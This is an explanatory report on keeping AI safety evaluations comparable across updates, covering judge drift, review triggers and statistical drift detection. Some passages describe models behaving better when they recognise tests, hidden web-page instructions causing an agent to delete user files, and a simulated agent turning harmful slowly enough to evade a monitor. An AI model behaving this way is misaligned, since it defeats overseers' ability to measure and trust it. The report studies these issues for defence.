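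Correcting the average does not make individual scores reliable. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. An AI developer could have the same problem if it uses a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, which a correction to the average can fix. If a new judge ranks the answers differently, no formula can convert the old scores into new ones, and reviewers have to rescore the old answers. Mistral's new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Judged by its average score alone, it seemed only to have become more lenient.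 Zhang and Yang say that developers should not use a judge that scores this way.

They recommend trying a new judge on anchor answers before it scores anything important, which takes about 200 calls. Reviewers should check first whether the scores bunch together, then whether the ranking has changed, and then whether the average has moved. The choice of anchors affects the result. The new Gemma judge was clearly stricter on a specially constructed set but not on ordinary proposals, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The direction of the difference also depended on the quality of the proposal, so a correction based on mediocre answers could be wrong for a new model that writes better ones.

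If scores fall after release, the developer has to work out whether the model or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Those answers never change, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini judge with another, and it identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge was instead given a stricter grading prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. If evidence of a change in both the model and the judge arrives at about the same time, the method always attributes the drop to the judge. A team that stopped there could miss a real decline in the model, so it should then use a single judge to score answers from both versions of the model.

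People's standards shift as well. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers grade the output of language models. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers at first rejected any list of names that contained a word that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those in which most words were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

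Such revisions are often improvements, since people cannot foresee every kind of mistake. But when graders adjust their standard to what the model produces, the standard can loosen as the model gets worse, as NASA's did when engineers judged new damage by comparing it with earlier damage. Reviewers can guard against this by mixing saved answers from older versions with the new ones, without telling the graders which is which. If the graders change a criterion, they should apply the revised version to both old and new answers.

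### When models recognize the test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can appear to improve without changing its behaviour towards users. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and 5% when it does not. If it recognizes 20% of the test items, its measured rate is 4.2%. If the next version behaves the same way but recognizes 80% of the items, the measured rate falls to 1.8%.

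Running the old version on the same items does not make the results comparable, because the two versions differ in how often they recognize the items as tests. Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested is not enough either. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's warning that this apparent improvement was "confounded", because the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

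For Opus 5, Anthropic's main remedy was to make its alignment tests more realistic by using its own code and material from real sessions. It still found elevated awareness of being tested, though less than in some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Fresh material from real use is harder to recognize as a test than items that have been used for years. But using it changes the test items, so both versions of the model should be tested on the same fresh sample.

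### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers can also link tests through the models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They estimated a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and predicted each score with the formula

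score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

Researchers can use the method to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but only if there is enough overlap in the benchmarks used across all the models. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

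This works well for following broad progress over several years, but less well for approving an update. A single number can hide differences between areas. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Some of the scores also came from outside sources that had tested models with different harnesses, so differences in test conditions could be mistaken for differences in ability.

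Anthropic's capability index uses a version of this method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130. Opus 5 scored 162.1, based on 40 benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. That interval is too wide to tell Opus 5 apart from Mythos 5, which scored 161.3.

### What each remedy costs

No single method controls the items, the grader and the conditions while also covering new abilities. The main options have different costs and weaknesses:

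| Option | What it makes comparable | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a sealed set of frozen items | Results on the same items over many releases | Secure storage, and less chance for outsiders to inspect the items | The items become less useful with age |
| Run stored old versions on each new suite | Old and new models under the same items, grader and conditions | A full extra run for each stored version, and upkeep of old software | Old models may not work with new tools |
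| Keep the same judge model | Grading across releases | Permanent access to the judge | It may misjudge kinds of answers it was not tested on |
| Recalibrate each new judge | Average strictness | Often 100 or more answers scored by people | It does not correct changes in ranking |
| Have people re-score a sample | The judge's scores with human judgement | Expert time, for every review | People's criteria also shift |

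Access to a judge can end without the developer's agreement. During the essay study, a provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts, so the researchers could not finish that comparison. A developer can avoid this problem by storing its own copy of a judge with downloadable weights.

For most updates, running the reference version alongside the candidate on the new suite is probably the most useful check for the effort. Both versions then face the same items, grader and conditions, and the extra run takes mostly computing time. A small sealed set can also help check whether the new suite has left out something the old one measured. People can then re-score the answers that matter most, especially when the grader is new.

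A sealed set becomes less useful over time, even if nobody leaks it. Its items become too easy for newer models, or models learn to recognize similar ones. Developers may also train for whatever the set measures, without ever showing the model the items. The same thing happens in schools, where gains on high-stakes state tests often fail to appear on NAEP, as *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time* notes. A developer can slow this down by using the sealed set only for major reviews and withholding the results for individual items from the people who train the model.

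Test items that are kept unchanged also go out of date. Haertel notes that NAEP's early goals for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and that its reading goals covered library card catalogues. An unchanged test of these skills would now measure something few people need. Old AI safety tests written for chatbots could likewise miss the risks of agents.

The remedy is to replace test items gradually. After its first mathematics test in 1972–73, NAEP released about half of the questions and kept the rest secret for the next test. The report on the reading anomaly recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive tests. An AI developer could similarly run new items alongside the old ones for at least two releases before retiring any old items.

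But each link between editions adds some error, and these errors can accumulate just as small changes in a model can, especially if they all make the newer version look better. Developers should therefore sometimes run one of the earliest model versions directly on the newest suite.

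## Deciding when small changes need a full new review

A developer that edits a system prompt every week cannot repeat every test each time. It needs a trigger, a condition under which an update must get a full new review. A full review judges the whole system against absolute thresholds, while a partial review examines only what has changed and relies on earlier conclusions about the rest. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have sorted changes this way for decades, and both have allowed dangerous products onto the market as small changes to older ones.

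### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation, by amending the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both crashes, new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail.

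The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess only the changed parts of an aircraft and the areas those changes affect. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for discrete changes but "did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration, and human factors issues". Boeing had presented each change separately, with evidence that the change met the relevant regulations.

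The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air show the weakness of this approach most clearly. Boeing had not altered them since the previous 737, and none of its changes affected them, so under the rule nobody had a reason to look at them again. But MCAS acted on their readings, so a false reading now had new consequences. The panel therefore recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

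The same thing could happen with an AI agent. Suppose an agent can already read web pages, and an update allows it to delete files. The browsing tool hasn't changed, but instructions hidden in a web page can now cause the agent to delete a user's work. A reviewer who tested only the delete function would miss this.

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to reflect this. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), the FAA's flight test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers told government investigators that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered among several documents, many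 of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. It concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger. That conclusion was reached in hindsight, but the documents support the point about missing information.

Boeing also relied on an old assumption about how quickly pilots react. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing reasoned that a faulty activation would move it only a little over one degree before the pilot responded. The panel found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure dated from an era when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and pilots in several studies took much longer.

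The MAX fits normalization of deviance only in part. NASA's engineers saw the damage to the O-rings and persuaded themselves to accept it, whereas many of the people responsible for approving MCAS did not know how it had changed. The case is better evidence that a review of separate changes can miss how they work together. It does resemble NASA's history in that people followed the procedure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed this in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, and blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes for "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The MAX also does not show that approving derivatives usually fails. In the five years before the panel reported, airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide.

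### How aviation regulators count accumulated change

The FAA issued the Changed Product Rule in 2000 because, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences from the original product". A manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if a change is "substantial", meaning so extensive that the manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance again for almost the whole product. FAA staff had no doubt that the 737 MAX was a derivative. Their guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural alterations and did not count new software or a new role for the crew.

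After the MAX accidents, an international group of regulators proposed a fixed reference for these decisions, called a reference type design. The FAA asked a committee drawn mainly from industry to work out the details. In its final report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) proposed that accumulated change in a large airplane should count as substantial when it affects at least three of five characteristics:

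| Characteristic | Example of a change that counts |
|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | Moving the engines from the tail to the wings |
| Airframe dimensions | Lengthening the fuselage by more than 40% |
| Aircraft systems | Accumulated changes that extensively affect the overall architecture or the crew's controls and displays |
| Propulsion | Engines that work on a different principle |
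| Thrust or weight | A change of more than 45% |

The percentages apply to accumulated change, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by adding 10% at a time. But an airplane could double its thrust and grow 50% longer and still meet only two of the five criteria. A software change like MCAS could count towards at most one of them.

The committee defended requiring several criteria by pointing out that no single number tracks how much evidence has gone out of date. One Cessna business jet gained up to 87% in weight or thrust over its initial version without needing anything close to a complete reassessment. The committee generally opposed judging changes against a reference other than the version being modified. It argued that the regulators' plan would discourage manufacturers from making changes that required a complete review, including safety improvements. For instance, a more powerful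 engine can help a small airplane climb clear of obstacles.

This is a serious objection, and it also applies to AI. If a full review takes months, a developer may delay a safety fix or divide a large update into pieces to avoid it. The committee does rule out one way of dividing changes by requiring the manufacturer to evaluate two modifications as one if they can only be installed together.

In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee offered a compromise in its *Addendum to Final Report*. An aircraft type could have several reference designs, but a version would qualify as one only if the manufacturer had shown that the whole aircraft met a single dated set of requirements. In one example, a new airliner still meets three outdated standards in parts that the redesign did not touch. The FAA can approve the airliner for sale, but the airliner cannot become a reference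 design until the manufacturer has brought those parts up to date. The proposal, which is advice to the FAA and not yet a rule, separates whether a version is good enough to release from whether later versions may rely on it. An AI developer could separate these decisions too.

### Chains of medical devices

Under US law, a company can get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for most moderate-risk medical devices by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. It usually does not need a clinical trial. The predicate may have gained clearance the same way, and this chain of comparisons can end with a device already on sale in 1976, when the modern law took effect.

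In a 2013 article, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced such a chain for the ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moves in a metal cup. The chain included 95 devices and spanned more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. One device can also have several predicates, so a new product may combine features that nobody has tested together.

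In a 2023 study of the chains of predicates behind medical AI devices, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found that more than a third of the devices they examined came directly from predicates that did not use AI. Reviewers can learn little from an older device without AI about the mistakes a trained model will make, though the finding does not show that any of these devices is unsafe.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes limits how far small changes can add up after a device is cleared. A company may make minor changes without asking for a new clearance, but it should compare each modified version with the device the FDA most recently cleared, not with the version it released last, and consider the combined effect of all changes since that clearance. The comparison starts again at the next clearance, however, so differences can still build up along a chain of clearances, which is how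 the hip implant ended up so far from its earliest predecessors.

For AI software, a company can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan." In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency recommended that these plans have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Because the company sets the limits before it knows the results, it cannot easily move them to fit a disappointing version. However, the plan cannot cover changes the company did not foresee.

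The 2022 law that authorized these plans also prevents one kind of chain, in which a version modified under a plan becomes the predicate for another device. A company may use as a predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed before those modifications.

### The EU's safe reference models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a similar shortcut. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were among the chairs of the working groups for its safety chapter. Before releasing a model, developers that sign the Code must identify and analyse the model's large-scale risks and decide whether they are acceptable. They can skip some related duties if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".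 Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

A model can serve as a safe reference if it meets three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable results and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
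- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models resembles the one for medical devices from before 1976, since an older model can qualify without ever having gone through the Code's assessment. In practice, an old AI model is often a strict reference, because it tends to be weaker and the new model has to match its low scores. It is a less reliable reference for behaviour, because it may have been careless or easy to manipulate, and few people may have checked.

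Under the Code of Practice, a new model counts as similarly safe or safer only if it meets three conditions. Its developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight tests must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known differences between the models that could materially increase the risk. Developers may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially raise the risk, but they must explain the comparison to the AI Office and leave a margin for uncertainty. The third condition is still easier to meet for a developer that investigates less, because it will know of fewer differences.

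The comparison can exempt a model from four duties:

| Duty | What the developer may skip |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluation by independent outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Free access for independent evaluators |
| Regular reporting | The update to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publication | A public summary of the model report |

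The developer must still assess the model and send a report to the AI Office. But the exemptions remove much of the outside scrutiny that could reveal a mistaken comparison.

The Code does not explicitly settle whether a model accepted in this way can become the next reference. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete any parts of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. This wording implies that a model accepted by comparison has not completed the full assessment and so cannot be a reference. A developer could reply that the exemptions are part of the process, so a model that used them has completed everything required of it.

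The stricter reading fits the text better, and the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. Under the looser reading, a developer could have outsiders test model A, accept B because it resembles A, and then accept C because it resembles B. Each model could be slightly more capable than the last, and no outsider would have to test B or C. The EU could prevent this by adding one sentence like the one in US device law. Until then, developers can avoid the problem by using only reference models that have had the complete assessment, including the outside evaluation.

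### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering). They also include new uses, serious incidents, near misses, and better tests that cast doubt on the old results. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed model.

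This rule is strong because the developer compares the current model with a written argument rather than with last month's version. Suppose the argument for accepting a model is that it cannot carry out a complete cyberattack without expert help. Five small updates could together make that false even if none did so alone. The developer's report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail, so that later reviewers know what to check.

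The developer has to interpret the word "materially", which is a weakness. The Code therefore also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, developers also run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute.

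### Triggers in company policies and California law

Early company policies set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a new evaluation. In May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these changes from the last model that had received such an assessment, so a series of small updates counted together toward the next one.

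Google later switched to describing the threshold in words. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Google's promise to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording can cover improvements that a compute count would miss, such as a better harness, but it also leaves more room for argument.

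Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account suggests that a developer should separate the trigger for a review from the decision to stop a release, because staff can more easily admit that a model needs another review if doing so does not automatically stop the release.

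California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves much of the definition of "substantially modified" to companies, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Accumulated change does count in determining which models the law covers, because the threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Gallagher doubts that the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter such large companies.

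### The dispute over Deep Think

Google's wording led to a dispute within months. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher tells the story from the group's viewpoint.

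A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests, and that they showed the update was safe enough to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model, and that for seven days the public had only the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

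The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro overstates the jump, because Deep Think uses extra reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro does not. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think, but an increase of almost 40 points from that score is still hard to call anything but "a material increase in performance". Better puzzle-solving does not prove that a model has become more dangerous, but the evaluation is meant to find out whether it has.

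Google may therefore have kept its promise, since it committed in the quoted words to evaluating the update and said it had done so. Outsiders could not check because Google did not publish the results at the time. Its first answer is more troubling than the missing document, because if an old evaluation still applies whenever the underlying model has the same name, a developer can greatly change what users can do without a new review. The EU Code avoids this by listing more inference compute as a possible reason for a new assessment.

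### What each kind of trigger misses

Most of these rules combine four kinds of trigger, and each has a characteristic gap:

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one change | A score rises by 10 points in one update | A series of smaller steps |
| Accumulated change | A score has risen by 10 points since the last full review | Anything the score does not measure, and changes that cancel out in an average |
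| Calendar | Six months have passed | Rapid change between the dates |
| New use | The system gets new tools, permissions or kinds of users | Changes inside the model while its official use stays the same |

Triggers based on new use also depend on someone noticing the change. The day a company adds a tool is easy to record, but its customers may give a chatbot more and more responsibility for medical or legal decisions over a year. The developer would have to monitor how people use the system to notice this shift.

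### When every change falls below the trigger

Suppose a developer tests how often its model succeeds at simulated cyberattacks. The model scored 20% at its last full review, and the developer has decided not to release a model that scores above 50% without stronger safeguards. Each month it releases an update that raises the score by 4 points.

If the developer orders a full review only when a single update raises the score by at least 10 points, none of the next 12 updates qualifies. The score passes the limit at the eighth update and reaches 68% by the twelfth, more than three times its starting value.

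Now suppose the developer counts the 10 points from the last full review:

| Update | Score | Change from last version | Change since last full review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4 | 4 | Partial review |
| 2 | 28% | 4 | 8 | Partial review |
| 3 | 32% | 4 | 12 | Full review |
| 4 | 36% | 4 | 4 | Partial review |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 8 | Partial review |
| 6 | 44% | 4 | 12 | Full review |
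| 7 | 48% | 4 | 4 | Partial review |
| 8 | 52% | 4 | 8 | Partial review, although the score is above the limit |
| 9 | 56% | 4 | 12 | Full review |

This is much better, but if the partial reviews look only at changes, the eighth update still goes out above the limit. A full review every six months would do worse here, because updates 8 to 11 would all go out above the limit before the review of update 12.

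The developer can close the gap by tightening the trigger for a full review as the model approaches the limit. The sixth update scores 44%, which is 6 points below the limit, so any later version that scores more than 6 points higher should get a full review before release. That would include the eighth update, which scores 8 points higher. The EU Code similarly requires the safety margin in an assessment to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Checking the score against the absolute limit at every partial review would also catch the eighth update, as long as the developer's monthly test is accurate enough.

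None of this helps with a change the test cannot detect. Suppose in the fifth month the developer lets the model work unattended for a whole day, while the test still stops it after ten minutes. The score would rise by its usual 4 points, and only a trigger for new uses would lead to a full review. A developer should therefore use several triggers, order a full review when any of them applies, and measure accumulated change from the last version that passed a full review.

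In a full review, reviewers must also judge whether the model is safe enough. If reviewers at the third update consider only whether 32% is tolerable compared with 20%, and those at the sixth only compare 44% with 32%, they will repeat the original mistake in steps of 12 points instead of 4.

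## Detecting slow drift with statistics

A developer that wants accumulated change to trigger a full review has to measure that change. Test scores vary by chance, so a slow decline can go unnoticed for months. Factories face the same problem when a machine gradually wears out, and statisticians have developed control charts for it since the 1920s. A control chart tracks repeated measurements and raises an alarm when they differ too much from what an unchanged process would produce.

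A chart can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or take too long to detect a real change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes the usual measures of both errors. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm if the process never changes, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. A stricter alarm limit makes both longer, so the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to detect real changes sooner.

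### A small weekly rise

Suppose a developer gives its model 1,000 fresh prompts every week and counts the bad answers. The known rate of bad answers is 2.0%, but it then starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. After ten weeks it is 3.0%, one and a half times the original rate.

The standard error of one week's result, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. A comparison of two weeks includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is 0.63 percentage points. The true weekly change is about a sixth of that, so week-on-week comparison is almost useless for detecting the drift. If the developer sets the limit so that chance alone would cross it once in 930 weeks, the comparison flags the drift about once in 550 weeks.

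The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. The developer first expresses each week's result as its distance from the baseline in standard errors:

zₜ = (this week's rate − 2.0) / 0.44

It then keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting k each week keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the floor at zero prevents a run of good weeks from hiding a later decline. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the size of the shift the developer wants to detect. A common choice is 0.5, for a shift of one standard error.

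With this choice, each week's z − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that week's result's likelihood after a shift of one standard error to its likelihood without one. An alarm at h = 5 therefore means that the results since the sum last left zero are at least e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under the shift as without it.

The table replaces each week's result with its expected value, so it leaves out chance variation:

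| Week | True rate | z | S with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 1.58 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.81 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 2.9% | 2.03 | 5.99 |

The sum passes 5 in week 9, when the rate is 2.9%. Through week 9, no single week is more than about two standard errors above the baseline, and a result of that size would be weak evidence on its own. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. A test that compares only the latest week with the baseline needs a limit of 3.07 standard errors to match that false-alarm rate. The expected result does not reach this limit until week 14, when the rate is 3.4%.

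Chance variation makes the difference smaller, because a random run of bad weeks can set off either alarm early. On average, the CUSUM would alarm in about week 8 and the single test in about week 10. The advantage grows as the drift slows. Documentation on the website of the R Project, which distributes free statistical software, reproduces published average alarm times for charts with equal false-alarm rates. When a process drifted by 0.24 standard errors a period, a single test took an average of 10.0 periods to alarm, and charts that pool past results took 7.6 to 8.0. At 0.01 standard errors a period, the single test took 96 periods and the fastest pooling chart took 54.

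The chart also helps find the cause. In the example, the sum was last at zero in week 2, so the developer should look first at what it changed around then. The developer should not treat the current rate as the new normal and restart the chart from there, because NASA turned accepted damage into a precedent in the same way.

### Choosing the limit

Raising h by 1 costs about a week of delay in this example and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer:

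| h | Average time between false alarms | Expected path crosses in | True rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 120 weeks | Week 7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | About 340 weeks | Week 8 | 2.8% |
| 5 | About 930 weeks | Week 9 | 2.9% |
| 6 | About 2,600 weeks | Week 10 | 3.0% |

These figures assume that the weekly results follow a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation when there are only about 20 bad answers a week. The single test would alarm at 34 or more bad answers, which an unchanged model would produce about once in 400 weeks rather than once in 930. The CUSUM is less affected, but a developer tracking uncommon events should calculate its limits from the counts themselves, which the R software can do.

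The baseline matters even more. The example treats 2.0% as known, but suppose the developer had estimated it from one week of 1,000 prompts and gotten 1.6%. An unchanged model's rate would then appear about one standard error above the baseline every week, and the CUSUM would give a false alarm within about ten weeks on average. Estimating the baseline from 20,000 prompts would reduce the likely error to 0.1 percentage points.

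Shin and colleagues note that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate, but only when the shift is sudden and its size is known. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five charts under gradual drift, and one designed for steady trends did best overall when false alarms were very rare. The results also suggest using a smaller k for very slow changes. When the drift was 0.1 standard errors a period, three versions of the CUSUM took between 14.2 and 15.4 periods to detect it, but at 0.0005 the version with k = 0.25 took 345 periods and the one with k = 0.75 took 470.

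An exponentially weighted moving average is simpler. It combines each new result with the previous average:

Wₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Wₜ₋₁

If λ is 0.2, this week's result makes up 20% of the average, and the weight of each earlier result shrinks by a fifth every week. According to lecture notes from Montana State University, the variance of this average settles at λ/(2 − λ) of the variance of a single result, so its standard error here is a third of a single result's. An alarm set at three of those standard errors would go off in week 8 if the results followed the expected path. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the method to Roberts in 1959 and describe it as useful for detecting small shifts. For most developers, having a sound baseline matters much more than which of the two charts they use.

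### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test limits the risk of a false alarm for only one look at the data. A developer that ran a new test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changed.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. One example is the betting stake in PACE, the rule for agents that edit their own prompts. PACE's 5% limit on errors holds no matter how often anyone checks the evidence.

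A single long bet works less well for monitoring a model over years. If the model behaves normally for the first year, the stake may shrink almost to nothing, and it must recover those losses before a later decline can trigger an alarm. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet in every period and adding up the stakes. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 periods. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution of the scores, which helps with language models because graders' scores seldom follow a standard one.

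Such a chart, however, will eventually give a false alarm. A developer can instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often means slower detection. For a routine weekly check, an occasional false alarm is probably better than slower detection, since it only requires an investigation.

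### Rolling baselines

All of these charts depend on a fixed baseline. Suppose the developer in the example instead compares each week with the average of the previous four. After the first few weeks, that average rises along with the current rate and stays 0.25 point below it. This gap is about half a standard error of the comparison, which is the amount k subtracts every week, so the expected sum stays close to zero. Chance could still set off an alarm, but evidence of the drift no longer accumulates, even though the rate reaches 7.2% after a year.

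This is incremental approval in statistical form: each week looks normal beside the last few.

Developers use rolling baselines because some change is legitimate. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered each other's questions and remembered the replies. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A control chart with limits fixed early in the simulation raised repeated false alarms, while one that recalculated its limits from the last 200 rounds raised few. But the second chart missed an agent that turned harmful slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between allowing legitimate change and detecting slow, harmful change.

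The trade-off is less severe for safety than the simulation suggests. An agent should update its knowledge of the weather, but it has no similar reason to comply with harmful requests more often each month. The baseline should stay fixed wherever the acceptable level does not change. A developer can also run a rolling chart to spot sudden faults, as long as it doesn't use that chart to dismiss the fixed chart's alarms.

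### Tests on language models

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), drew wide attention to changes in deployed models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less to prompts asking it to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

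The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study partly measured formatting. In its coding test, the newer GPT-4 added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unedited, and the researchers counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. The objection is sound for the coding test but does not explain the prime-number result.

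*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed for repeated checks. The test gives the same prompts to a fixed baseline model and the current one, scores both sets of answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and bets on whether the scores differ. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to place the next bet. Because the baseline stays fixed, the test measures the combined effect of small changes.

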